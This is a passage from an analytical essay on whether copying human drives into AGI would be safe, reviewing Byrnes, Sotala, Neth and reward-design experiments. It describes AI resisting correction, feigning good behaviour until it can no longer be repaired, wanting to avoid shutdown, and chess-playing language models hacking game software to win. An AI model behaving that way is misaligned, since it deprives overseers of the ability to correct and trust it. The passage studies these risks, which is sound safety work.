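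All this assumes that AGI will resemble a brain, with one system that never stops learning and a separate one that supplies rewards. Byrnes expects this because he doubts that large language models, which first learn by imitating human text, will lead to AGI. Many AI researchers disagree, and Marblestone accepts that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use to AI safety. Developers also train language models with rewards, so the choice of reward still matters for them. But a model that has already learned a lot from human writing is a very different learner from a newborn brain.

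Mineault and colleagues describe Byrnes's proposal with approval but don't evaluate it separately, because it overlaps with others in their survey. Their support is therefore a sign of interest among neuroscientists more than an independent check of the proposal.

### The easy and hard safety arguments

Byrnes describes an easy argument and a hard one for trusting a social-instinct AGI. The easy argument is that the system lies within the human range in every respect, so everything people know about human behaviour applies to it. The hard argument requires a theory of how innate drives combine with experience to produce moral intuitions, which Byrnes says would fill a textbook that nobody has written. With that theory, designers could work out which features of drives and upbringing matter and build a system accordingly.

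Byrnes also says that only the hard argument will be available. A machine is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and researchers are unlikely to recover every circuit. The machine may also be more intelligent than any person. Byrnes imagines a system with ten times as many virtual neurons as a human skull could hold, and admits he doesn't know whether the extra intelligence would change what it wanted. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness in people. He considers the mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley both brilliant, for example, but he thinks only Noether was a good person. Even if people showed a clear pattern, he would hesitate to extend it far beyond them.

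This is a serious concession, because much of the appeal of transfer comes from the human example. Humans are evidence that these drives can produce kindness in creatures with human bodies, upbringing and power. Editing the drives weakens the evidence further, because if designers raise compassion above the level of any living person, they can't observe the effects in people. An exact copy would stay closer to the evidence, but it would also include human spite.

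Mineault and colleagues draw on another living example, domesticated animals, in a proposal they call "AI domestication". They argue that these animals cooperate with people because the two share neural circuits for social behaviour. They propose training AI systems through stages modelled on evolution, so that the systems develop similar foundations and need fewer explicit rules. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, a co-author, told the podcast host Middlebrooks (2024) that alignment is in some sense the most fundamental of the questions on which biology might inform AI. Dogs and horses are good evidence that shared social drives can help different species live together. But people bred them for many generations, could get rid of the dangerous ones, and were always more intelligent than the animals. Marblestone also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself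 might not carry over to superintelligence.

### Drives without their restraints

A partial copy of human drives could be more dangerous than it looks, because some drives may be safe only in combination with others. Byrnes suggests that researchers might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social intuitions and behaviour. The missing circuits might include the ones that restrain the rest. In a simple case, a machine might get hunger without the signal that ends a meal. It might also get the human wish for approval without the discomfort people feel when they win approval by lying, or the urge to protect its friends without any reluctance to hurt strangers. Nobody yet knows which social circuits restrain which, so designers could leave out a restraining circuit without noticing.

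Researchers trying to copy human drives could also look in the wrong part of the brain. Byrnes traces all human motives to the steering subsystem, but many evolutionary psychologists, including Tooby, Cosmides and Steven Pinker, believe evolution also built specialised abilities into the cortex. If they are right, a perfect copy of the steering subsystem would still omit part of what makes people social.

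Even a complete set of circuits might not receive the right inputs. The laughter circuit in Byrnes's example begins with tickling and rough play, and a machine without a body would have neither. Its designers would have to supply a substitute, and the system might learn to connect the drive to something else. Compassion could have a similar problem if children learn it partly from seeing faces and hearing voices in person, because the machine would get these only from video.

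Tests would reveal some of these faults. Researchers who train systems by reward usually run a system, see what it does wrong, change the reward or the training, and try again. Byrnes thinks this will work well for years and then fail, because a sufficiently good planner will treat its programmers' corrections as an obstacle to plan around. He would also use sandbox tests and tools for examining a system's inner workings, but he doubts they would be enough. A weak system with a missing restraint would probably misbehave in front of its designers, who could then repair it, but a much stronger system with the same fault might foresee the repair and behave well until they could no longer repair it.

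## What the drives fail at

A proxy can fail only in relation to some goal, and we can judge a human drive against at least three: genetic reproduction, the person's own considered aims (what they would still want after learning the facts and thinking them over), and the interests of other people. A behaviour can serve one of these goals and damage another.

| | Genetic reproduction | The person's considered aims | Other people's interests |
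|---|---|---|---|
| Eating sweets | Mild failure if it leads to early illness | Failure for people who eat more than they want to | Little effect |
| Contraception | Failure | Usually a success | Usually harmless, often helpful |
| Heroin | Failure | Failure for addicts who want to stop | Often a failure, as when a parent neglects a child |
| Cruelty | Sometimes a success, as for a raider who wins land and has more children | Success if the person approves of it on reflection | Failure |

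These are rough judgements about typical cases, and a different example could change an entry. With contraception, human drives fail only at reproduction. Designers don't want an AI system to make as many copies of itself as it can, so they needn't worry if its drives fail in the same way. Addiction is a failure by the addict's own standards. A machine with a comparable weakness might be useless to its owners, but it would endanger them only if it took their resources or resisted them to protect its supply.

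Cruelty is more worrying for transfer because a person can be cruel without anything in them malfunctioning. A raider who enjoys defeating his neighbours may gain land and children, and may still be proud of himself in old age. His drives have served his genes and his own aims, and have harmed only his neighbours. Whether a transfer is safe therefore depends mainly on how the system's drives affect others.

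Critics usually illustrate the argument about stronger optimizers with sweets, games and drugs, which mostly harm the people who consume them. But foresight and self-control might protect a capable machine from harming itself and still leave everyone else worse off. If the machine wanted to dominate people, it would be more dangerous without an addiction to distract it.

### The dispute over evolution's goal

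People who expect a capable mind to depart from its designer's purpose still often cite contraception. On the standard account, the sex drive was a proxy for reproduction until contraceptives separated the two. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* explains why evolution never gave animals the real goal. A reptile can't understand alleles (versions of a gene), but it can feel friction on its genitals, so selection produced a drive for that friction. As long as sex reliably led to offspring, there was little selection pressure for a better proxy.

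Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes a version of this argument from Yudkowsky, who argues that people drifted away from reproductive success only some time after they began farming. He says this happened when technology advanced in a burst too fast for natural selection to correct the drives, and many of the conditions that had kept those drives tied to reproduction disappeared at once.

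Sotala denies that evolution ever had a single goal for human drives to fail at. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour, starting with 100 moths that carry 120 copies of an allele for lightness and 80 of an allele for darkness. He lets every moth with two light alleles breed, along with three-quarters of those with one and half of those with none, since some of these look light enough to him. Each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, and in total these carry 5,400 copies of the light allele and 2,600 of the dark one. Dividing by the original numbers gives a fitness of 45 for the light allele and 32.5 for the dark one. These figures measure how strongly the breeder favoured light moths, but he was never trying to achieve them.

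The traits that natural selection favours also keep changing. Soot from factories favoured dark moths in English cities, and cleaner air later favoured light ones. In people, Sotala argues, selection favoured several separate desires, including those for sex, for having children and for looking after them, along with a way of weighing these against everything else people want. Foragers, who have to carry their young, want fewer children than farmers, who can put them to work. Long before the pill, foragers limited their families by infanticide. Researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia. Modern couples who choose to have one child or none may be weighing their desires much as foragers did.

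One reader of Sotala's essay objected that a breeder chooses a colour and makes reproduction follow from it, whereas in the wild a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction look more like the target than any colour does. Another reader called infanticide a terrible substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. The same reader pointed to sperm banks, which almost no men use to spread their genes. Sotala replied that no sperm banks existed when human drives evolved, so selection couldn't have favoured using them. This explains the men's behaviour, but it also supports the critics' claim that drives don't adjust to new opportunities.

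In the discussion, Sotala accepts that a drive keeps operating after its consequences have changed, so designers can't assume a machine will hold to the purpose they had in mind. But he rejects the claim that human history shows such a machine would go catastrophically wrong by default. A tribal warrior might despise office workers, but people today still enjoy valour and prowess in sport and fiction, and the warrior could understand wanting to wipe out a disease.

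One of his critics pointed out that some drives, such as the one for breathing, fix the behaviour, while curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do. The critic's example was disease. For most of history nobody could eradicate one, but with new knowledge the same drives led people to eradicate smallpox. A more capable reasoner could presumably move even further from its earlier behaviour without any change in its drives. The critic was defending the comparison between evolution and AI, but smallpox is also an example of such a change in behaviour going very well.

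Another reader described the stakes with two arrows, one for the direction in which people want the world to go and one for the direction in which a machine pushes it. Roughly,

benefit to people = distance the machine moves the world × cosine of the angle between the arrows

If the direction a machine pushes is 60° from the direction that does the most good, the cosine is 0.5, and a machine that pushes ten times as far does ten times as much good. At 120° the cosine is −0.5, so the stronger machine does ten times as much harm. Extra strength can't turn a benefit into harm if the angle stays the same. Critics of copied drives therefore have to show that the angle widens as a machine reaches states where its drives are wrong.

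The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller also thinks evolution has done fairly well. He compares people to genes and a superintelligent machine to an animal's brain, because genes are slower and stupider than the brains they build. Yet most living animals learn to pursue what helps their genes. Miller attributes this to a large number of specialised drives, which had to be hard to satisfy without helping the genes. If a male animal's only sexual goal were to ejaculate near females, for example, he could achieve it without mating.

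Miller doesn't find this record reassuring, because the animals alive today descend from rare successes among an immense number of failures, and AI designers can't risk failing so often. A commenter replied that evolution solves easy and hard problems alike by trial and error, so all those failures are weak evidence of how hard the task would be for an engineer.

What superstimuli imply for copied drives depends on which account is right. If the standard one is, designers who copied the wish for approval to make a machine kind might get one that kept seeking approval even when doing so no longer led to kindness. It is fair to draw that lesson from contraception, even though contraception itself usually harms nobody. Sotala's account gives some reassurance that a machine would not abandon its drives for something alien, but it offers no protection from superstimuli, because someone who lives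 on sweets is still following the taste for sweetness. Miller's account suggests that copied drives would come with some defences against easy satisfaction. But selection tested those defences only against the abilities of animals, and it kept whatever served the genes, which could include cruelty.

### Drives as part of human values

One could object that human drives aren't proxies for human values. People don't love their children or enjoy their friends' company as a means to something else. That love and enjoyment are part of what makes a life good, so a machine that shared the drives would share some human values directly.

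Neth doesn't discuss drives, but his model of proxies shows why this objection is incomplete. Something people value can still do harm when a system treats it as the only thing they value. In his example of happiness and beauty, happiness is half of what matters, yet pursuing it alone leaves no beauty.

Neth takes the general result from earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If resources are limited and increasing any feature uses more of them, an optimizer that fully maximises a proxy will push every feature the proxy ignores to its lowest possible level. Otherwise, it could reduce an ignored feature slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature that counts, and score higher. Suppose a machine's drives respond to its own comfort and its friends' company but not to strangers. Comfort and friendship may be valuable, but the machine could raise its score by taking any land or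 energy that strangers use.

Whether the outcome is worse than the present depends on how much the ignored features matter. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some ignored feature is now above its minimum and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The welfare of strangers plausibly meets this condition, since no amount of comfort for one machine would make up for everyone else living as badly as possible. Full optimization would then leave the world worse than it is now. But the theorem describes only where the process ends, and the harm might begin early or very late. The theorem also assumes that more of a counted feature always scores higher, which isn't true of food for an animal that is already full.

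The defender could respond by copying every drive, so that the machine responded to everything people's drives respond to. But Neth points out that a proxy can include all the right features and still give them the wrong weights. Editing the drives would change their weights. A more basic problem is that one person's drives can be part of that person's values and still leave out much of what matters to other people.

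Neth's paper builds on work by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose *Value Capture* (2024) describes two people who planned a long European holiday around their Fitbits and refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't involve enough steps. Nguyen calls this value capture, which happens when a person's surroundings supply a simplified version of their values and the simple version takes over. Neth agrees that something has gone wrong in such cases but doesn't think simplification alone explains it, because a simple goal can be useful when the full one is too complicated to measure.

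Nguyen's account of how people improve their values helps the defender more. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he argues that people try out goals and use their feelings to adjust them. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and he came home restored and happy. If he is right, boredom and interest help people find out what to value. A machine without anything similar might not notice that a goal had stopped being worthwhile.

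The same feelings can also mislead people. Nguyen thinks scores are seductive partly because a clear goal is pleasant to pursue, as in a game. He is mainly concerned with whether values suit the person or group that holds them. That is a sensible test for a climber, but a raider might adjust his goals carefully and conclude that raiding suits him perfectly. A machine that adjusted its goals by boredom and interest could likewise arrive at values that suit the machine.

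### Copied drives serve the copy

Hunger makes an animal want food for itself. A machine with a version of human hunger would likewise want its own supply of energy, and that hunger would not make it want to feed people. A machine with a human fear of death would want to keep running when its owners wanted to switch it off.

AI researchers have met this problem when trying to teach machines what people want. A robot that watched its owner in the morning could infer that the owner strongly wants coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee" (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a game between a human, who knows their own reward function, and a robot, which doesn't know it. The robot's payoff is the human's reward, so the robot does well when the human gets coffee, and it has a reason to watch, ask questions and learn. Transfer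 instead makes a version of the human reward function the machine's own.

How much the machine competed with people would depend on what it wanted. Energy is scarce, but people and machines could produce more of it. Safety is harder to share if people are safe only when they can switch the machine off. Status is even harder to share, because one party usually gains it only when another loses it. In such cases, wanting the same things makes conflict more likely, even when the drives work properly. A more capable machine would win these conflicts more often.

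Designers might supply such drives with good intentions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions that people who want a more human-like companion may give an AI a goal of self-preservation. The paper mainly warns that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a capable system might try to do so even without being given that goal. Leaving out the fear of death would not remove this danger. But a system that preserves itself only to finish a task has no reason to keep doing so once the task is done, whereas an innate fear of death would persist.

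Self-interest does have an advantage, because it lets employers and courts influence people with money and penalties. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that these methods are hard to apply to AI systems, which arguably have no self-interest to appeal to. Developers might one day build self-interest into AI systems, but the paper warns that systems that pursued their own financial interests could make the alignment problem worse.

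Designers could instead remove the selfish drives and reward the machine for helping others. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) defines kindness as a motivation to maximise another individual's reward. This definition doesn't specify which of that person's wants the machine should serve. A machine that maximised a person's innate rewards might supply endless sweets, or heroin. To serve the person's considered aims, it would have to work out what those were. The paper acknowledges that a machine can't know another individual's reward function perfectly and must estimate it. A strong optimizer might then exploit errors in that estimate, much as it might exploit errors in its own drives.

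## Whether a reward tuned for a weak learner misleads a strong one

Designing a reward for an artificial learner resembles, on a small scale, the way evolution shaped human drives. Designers know what a system should achieve, but a limited system often learns better from a reward that differs from that goal. From 2009, a few computer scientists studied which rewards suit which learners. If the best reward depends on a learner's limits, drives that suited human ancestors might not suit a machine without those limits.

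### The best reward for a given agent

Researchers usually use one reward both to teach an agent and to judge how well it has done. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated these two jobs. Fitness, F, measures how well a life went from the point of view of evolution or a designer. The internal reward, R, is the signal from which the agent, A, learns. To find the best reward, the researchers try many candidates, let the agent live many lives with each, and keep the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

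best R for A = the R that maximises the expected value of F(a life of A with reward R)

The average covers all the environments the agent might encounter. A different agent may therefore need a different reward, even if the environments and the measure of fitness stay the same.

In one experiment, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each step it isn't hungry, and a meal relieves its hunger for only one step. Drinking earns no points, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

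Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best reward gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1 for being only thirsty, and 0.5 for being neither. The agent was hungry most of the time, so the 0.04 gap between the first two numbers mattered most, and it acted as a mild penalty for thirst. Every reward that beat the best one based on fitness alone included some penalty for thirst. When the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough.

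Another experiment produced something like play. Food was inside closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward made it slightly less unpleasant to have a box half open, so the agent practised on the empty boxes and had already learned to open them when the food appeared.

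These experiments support the idea that a drive can help an animal without resembling fitness, but they don't show that such a drive would mislead a better learner. A perfect planner with the best reward from the food-and-water world would probably behave almost exactly as fitness requires. Being fed earns at least 0.5, which is ten times the largest penalty, so the planner would drink when it had to and otherwise eat.

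### How the best reward changes with the agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the limits directly. A simulated bird hunts for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and whenever it eats the worm, another appears in a different corridor. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, none of its plans leads to food, and it wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a bonus for variety:

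reward = *b* × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *c* × (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *k* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, and *b* and *c* are weights the researchers chose separately for each planning depth. The bonus made the bird explore systematically. It helped most at intermediate depths, where a bird with the bonus sometimes did as well as a bird that planned two steps further without it. A bird that planned eight steps ahead could plan a path to any worm, so no bonus could improve on the plain reward for eating.

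Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general, so that an agent without limits would need no reward except its designer's goal. If they are right, some human drives may exist only to make up for what human ancestors couldn't foresee or work out. But the researchers chose a new reward for each planning depth, so they never tested the short-sighted bird's reward in the far-sighted one. That test would be closer to giving human drives to a more capable optimizer.

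Their next experiment suggests what might happen. This bird could plan without limit but could see the worm only when standing on it. Rewarded only for eating, it caught about one worm in 100,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. With the best weights, 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for variety, it caught about 75 worms in 1,000 steps. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked caught about 115.

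If a bird that could see the worm had those weights, repeating an action after 20 steps instead of 5 would earn it an extra 0.989 × (0.95 − 0.80), or about 0.148, slightly more than it would earn from a worm. A good enough planner might therefore pass up worms to vary its movements, even though the same restlessness would have helped the bird with poor sight find food.

A drive that responds to the learner's own mistakes might fade as the learner improves, while a drive for variety as such would not. In one world, a bird couldn't tell two neighbouring squares of a dark room apart, so its predictions there kept failing. The best reward included a penalty for visiting places where its predictions had recently been wrong, and the bird learned to avoid the room. A bird with better senses would predict correctly there and so receive almost no penalty.

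The dark-room reward also did well in a different world, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. In 1,000 steps there, the bird caught about 78 worms with the dark-room reward, 81 with a reward tuned to the new world, and 34 with the plain reward for eating. The best possible result was about 83. This is some evidence that tuned rewards can work in unfamiliar conditions, though both worlds were tiny and had the same obstacle, a place the bird couldn't model.

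### An agent that outlives its reward

In his doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) varied how long an agent lived. The agent could stay in one place and eat worms, each worth 0.04 to the designer. It could also carry a worm uneaten to the far side of the grid and use it to catch a fish worth 1, but it needed about 12,000 steps to learn to do this.

For lives of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward led the agent to eat worms. When the agent had enough time to learn to fish but not enough to benefit from it, the best reward made fish very unpleasant, although the designer valued fish most. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward made fish very pleasant and worms very unpleasant, which stopped the agent from eating its bait.

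Sorg compared an agent given the best reward for a 25,000-step lifetime, which ate worms, with one given the best reward for 26,000 steps, which fished. The worm-eater soon settled into a steady gain of 0.04 per step. The fisher started slowly but had overtaken it by step 26,000 and was gaining faster. An agent that kept the worm-eater's reward would fall further behind the longer it lived, and its dislike of fish would discourage it from discovering that fishing yields more.

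Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to giving a weak agent's reward to a stronger one, but the stronger agent has more time to learn, with no greater intelligence. It also only misses a chance to improve, since it keeps eating worms at the same rate as before. Critics of transfer predict a worse failure, in which a stronger agent does active harm because of a drive that was once useful.

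### Wants that make up for poor information

Economists have studied the same question in people. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue that another reason brains reward food and not offspring is that animals don't understand how their actions affect reproduction. An animal that understood the world perfectly would do best if it wanted only descendants, but one with an imperfect understanding benefits from wanting food and sex for their own sake.

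Evolution could in principle have given animals better knowledge instead, but building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more trial and error than building in a taste for carrots. Random mutation can easily make an animal like carrots slightly more, and selection then keeps whatever amount works. An animal also couldn't work out for itself which nutrients lead to healthy births, because it wouldn't live long enough to see the pattern.

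In the model, an animal decides whether to eat something. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. If *p* is the chance of success after eating and *q* is the chance after refusing, the animal should eat whenever *p* is greater than *q*. It doesn't know either number, so it forms an estimate δ of the difference. It values success at 1 and also gets a pleasure *y* from the food itself. It eats if

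δ + *y* > 0

The best *y* depends on how the animal misjudges close decisions. Suppose the true difference averages *a* + *b*δ. The best *y* is then *a*/*b*, because an animal with that much appetite is undecided exactly when eating makes no difference to its chances. If eating really makes no difference, on average, whenever the animal estimates that it makes none, *a* is 0 and the animal needs no appetite. Being right on average over all its decisions isn't enough, because the appetite changes only the close ones. If its estimates carry little information, *b* is close to 0 and the best appetite is very strong. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people, who are very unlikely to know of a good reason to go without blinking for long, can't choose to do so.

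The same equations show how a want could mislead an animal that became better informed. Let *a* be 0.1 and *b* be 0.5, so the best *y* is 0.2, and assume the relationship is exact. A risky meal lowers the animal's chance of success by 10 percentage points, but the animal estimates a loss of 40. Its appetite of 0.2, or 20 points, doesn't outweigh that loss, so it rightly refuses. Another meal raises the chance of success by 5 points, but the animal estimates a loss of 10. Its appetite outweighs that loss, so it rightly eats.

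If the animal now judges both meals correctly but its appetite stays at 0.2, it still eats the good meal, but it also eats the risky one. It now sees a loss of only 10 points from the risky meal, and it would accept any loss below 20. Its decisions are worse than before because the old appetite corrected for a mistake that the animal no longer makes.

This is the clearest theoretical support for the objection to copied drives, but it depends on the kind of mistake. The animal in the example was consistently too fearful. If its estimates had also contained large random errors, removing them could have helped it more than its outdated appetite hurt it. The harm was also limited, because the animal still cared about success and refused any meal that would lose it 20 points or more. A machine with a copy of the appetite but no concern for success would have no such limit. Designers who copied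 drives would therefore need to make the machine care about what the drives were for.

Samuelson and Swinkels extend the model to temptation. A hunter can judge fairly well whether a hunting trip is dangerous, but has little idea whether a famine will come next year. So it helps if he finds it unpleasant to leave a steak in front of him uneaten. He will then rarely refuse food that he has, but can still decide against a foolish hunt. On this view, the temptation to eat the cashews on the table is useful. A machine that could predict famines wouldn't need such temptation, and having it would only make the machine harder to talk out of taking whatever was within reach.

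Samuelson and Swinkels' model explains familiar behaviour, but they don't test it against data. Nobody knows how much of any human appetite makes up for poor information, so we can't say how much of it a better-informed machine should lose.

### Rewards that fit one learning algorithm

If rewards make up for a learner's weaknesses, a reward that works for one learner should often fail for another. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in the food-and-water world in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They call a reward *overfitted* if it does better than some other reward with the learners its designer chose it for, but worse than that same reward across a wider range of learners.

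Booth and colleagues trained a simple learner on 5,196 rewards, then changed one of its settings and trained it again. When they changed the discount γ from 0.99 to 0.8, the rankings of the rewards before and after had a correlation of only 0.07. A reward that beat another at the first setting had roughly a 54% chance of beating it at the second. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by people. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, and a reward that scored about 232,000 with one algorithm scored 107 with another.

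The discount factor, γ, matters most for the question of stronger optimizers, because a learner with a γ of 0.99 gives far more weight to distant rewards than one with a γ of 0.8. One reward function gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for every other state. The short-sighted learner scored roughly seven times as much with it as the far-sighted one. That reward still favours eating, so the far-sighted learner probably failed to learn the task in time rather than finding a loophole. The experiment shows that how well a reward works depends on the learner, but that doesn't mean a stronger learner exploited an error in it.

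Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the task. Of the 22 whose results could be tested for overfitting, 15 had overfitted, meaning they had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice when used with at least one standard algorithm.

The researchers then used an almost perfect planner to find the best behaviour under each participant's reward. For 53% of participants, that behaviour was wrong in at least some grid layouts. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, since this seemed better than being both. Under that reward, an agent does best by staying near the water and drinking forever.

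This comes close to giving a reward to a very strong optimizer, and about half of the rewards failed. Usually they failed because people rated how good each situation was and forgot that an agent could collect the same reward repeatedly. Evolution doesn't reason this way and tests drives over whole lives, but it could test them only with the learners that existed. An animal too restless to stay by the water would have done well enough with that participant's reward, so there would have been no selection pressure to correct that reward.

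Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their study has a limited scope. It used one small world, and its rewards consisted of four numbers. It also doesn't establish that the faulty rewards had worked well with weaker learners, so it can't show that the rewards failed because the learners were stronger.

### A worked example with sweetness

An invented example separates the effect of a stronger optimizer from the effect of a new environment. Suppose that sweetness, *s*, is good for an animal up to 10 and increasingly bad for it after that:

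fitness = *s* if *s* is 10 or less

fitness = 30 − 2*s* if *s* is more than 10

The animal's drive rewards only sweetness. The animal compares *n* foods chosen at random and eats the sweetest. In the ancestral world, all levels of sweetness from 0 to 10 are equally common. The range extends to 12 in a slightly changed world and to 20 in the new world. The table gives the animal's average fitness in all three.

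| Foods compared | Sweetness 0–10 | Sweetness 0–12 | Sweetness 0–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 7.06 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 7.74 | −6.4 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 6.24 | −9.6 |

The sweetest of *n* foods has an average sweetness of *n*/(*n* + 1) times the top of the range. In the ancestral world, the sweetest of ten foods therefore has an average sweetness of 9.09 and the same average fitness. In the new world, its sweetness averages 18.2 and is almost always in the harmful range, so its fitness averages about 30 − 2 × 18.2, or −6.4.

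Better search always helps in the ancestral world, so natural selection would favour keener eyes and a wider search, and the drive's error above a sweetness of 10 would never show. The same improvement does harm in the new world, where the animal would be better off choosing at random. The harm requires both better search and sweeter foods. An animal that compares a hundred foods is safe as long as nobody makes anything sweeter than 10, and an animal that eats whatever it comes across loses only half its fitness when sweeter foods appear.

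In the slightly changed world, the animal's fitness rises to a peak of about 8 when it compares five or six foods, then falls as it compares more. With a hundred foods its fitness is 6.24, still above the 5.5 it gets without any search. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in their experiments on learned proxies.

The example shows that the critics' argument is coherent, but its numbers don't indicate how common such cases are. The harm would not occur if the drive had a set point and rewarded a sweetness of 10 more than any higher or lower level. The animal is also strong only in how widely it searches. It doesn't learn from illness or foresee it, as a capable planner could.

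### When optimizing a proxy stays harmless

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about features that the reward leaves out holds only if those features compete with the rewarded ones for the same resources. This assumption fails in the food-and-water world, where an agent can't eat when it is thirsty. A good planner rewarded only for eating will therefore also look after its water supply.

A proxy that is safe because it depends on something valuable stops being safe when that dependence ends, and a stronger optimizer is better at finding substitutes. For example, a machine with a drive for company might protect people's health because dead people can't keep it company. But it might then build artificial companions, much as people learned to make sweet food without fruit, and no longer need people.

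Designers can also construct a bonus that stays harmless however strong the learner becomes. Sorg describes an early attempt to teach an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent received a small bonus for moving in the right direction and lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles and collected the bonus repeatedly. In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general solution. The designer gives each situation a score, called its potential, and pays

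bonus = γ × potential of the next situation − potential of the present situation

A cyclist earns a bonus for moving towards the goal and loses it by moving back. Over a lifetime, the discounted bonuses add up to the same total whatever the cyclist does. They can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, so a perfect optimizer can't exploit them.

The taste for sweetness doesn't work like this, because eating a second cake doesn't take away the pleasure people got from the first. Sorg also found that some limited agents do better with other kinds of reward. If selection favoured whatever worked best for creatures with limited abilities, there is no particular reason to expect it to have produced drives that would be safe in a perfect optimizer. Designers could try to convert some drives to the safe form, but they might lose part of what made those drives useful.

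Some bonuses for exploration disappear with experience. A program that chooses between slot machines can receive extra reward for trying one it has rarely used, and the bonus shrinks as it learns how often that machine pays. A better learner therefore ends up pursuing only the designer's goal. Human curiosity about a particular thing also tends to fade once the thing is familiar, so curiosity may be one of the safer drives to copy. But a capable machine could keep finding new things to be curious about, and some of its experiments might be dangerous.

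### Locating the breaking point

Optimization may help up to a point and then do harm. Maier, Maier and David (2025) claim in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate that point in advance. They write about general-purpose AI systems, not drives, but their argument would apply to any proxy for what people want.

It begins with two gaps. A trained system never satisfies its training objective exactly, because its data, its size and its training time are all limited. The objective also fails to capture everything its developers want. What happens under strong optimization depends on how large the gap between proxy and goal can become. Maier and colleagues draw on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work and on a later paper by Majka and El-Mhamdi, which distinguishes three outcomes:

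- In the benign case, extreme successes are more common than extreme errors, and further optimization remains useful.
- In the weak case, the link between proxy and goal fades away, and further optimization achieves nothing.
- In the strong case, the link becomes negative, and further optimization does harm.

A developer would need to know how the errors are distributed to tell which case applies. Maier and colleagues argue that this is impossible because nobody can express what people want mathematically, which they would have to do to calculate how far the proxy departs from it. They consider the strong case a plausible default, because human preferences are complicated and a proxy leaves many of them out. They conclude that developers need a limit on optimization.

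The sweetness example supports part of this claim. If the sweetest food scores 11, the animal does best by comparing eleven or twelve foods, but if it scores 12, the best number drops to five or six. Someone who slightly misjudged the range would be badly wrong about how much search was safe. A capable system might also change the range, as people did when they refined sugar. Maier and colleagues mention that systems can alter the conditions their training depended on, but they leave this out of their main argument because the research is at an early stage.

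The rest of the claim is weaker. People can often measure progress toward a goal they can't define. Doctors have no formula for health, but they can usually tell when a patient is getting worse. Developers could increase a system's abilities in small steps and check after each one whether people were better off. They would learn that they had gone too far only afterward, which is acceptable if the harm is small and reversible. Maier and colleagues expect that a capable system would resist correction, which would make the harm permanent. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from Goodhart's law and needs evidence about how such systems behave.

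In an experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues, language models played against a strong chess program. Models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the game's software after working out that they couldn't win by legal moves. Their ability to judge their position helped them find a way around the rules. But the models had to register a win and had nothing like a human reluctance to cheat, so the result provides little evidence about whether such a reluctance would survive in a capable system.

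Maier and colleagues suggest that developers might stop optimization early and leave a safety margin. But developers cannot tell whether a particular limit leaves a margin unless they can roughly estimate where the breaking point is. Such estimates are probably possible for some drives. Researchers can study how people's health changes as their food becomes sweeter, and designers could use the results to estimate roughly where the taste for sweetness begins to mislead. These studies could cover only foods that people know how to make.

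The strong case is also not clearly the default. The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions. Not knowing which family applies is a good reason for caution where a mistake would be permanent, but it is no reason to assume the worst family.

None of the rewards in these experiments came from a brain. The rewards for the bird and the thirsty agent contained a handful of numbers that depended on simple facts, such as whether the agent had just eaten. Human drives are far more numerous, and the social ones seem to respond to things a person has to learn about, such as a friend's opinion. The planners also pursued their rewards directly, whereas a more brain-like learner may judge its plans by learned values. *Reward Function Design* explains that these values can differ from the reward in unfamiliar situations. A closer test would tune a varied set of drives to a weak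 learner, keep the drives fixed, and then give the learner better foresight and more power over its world.

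## How far drives fail in animals and people

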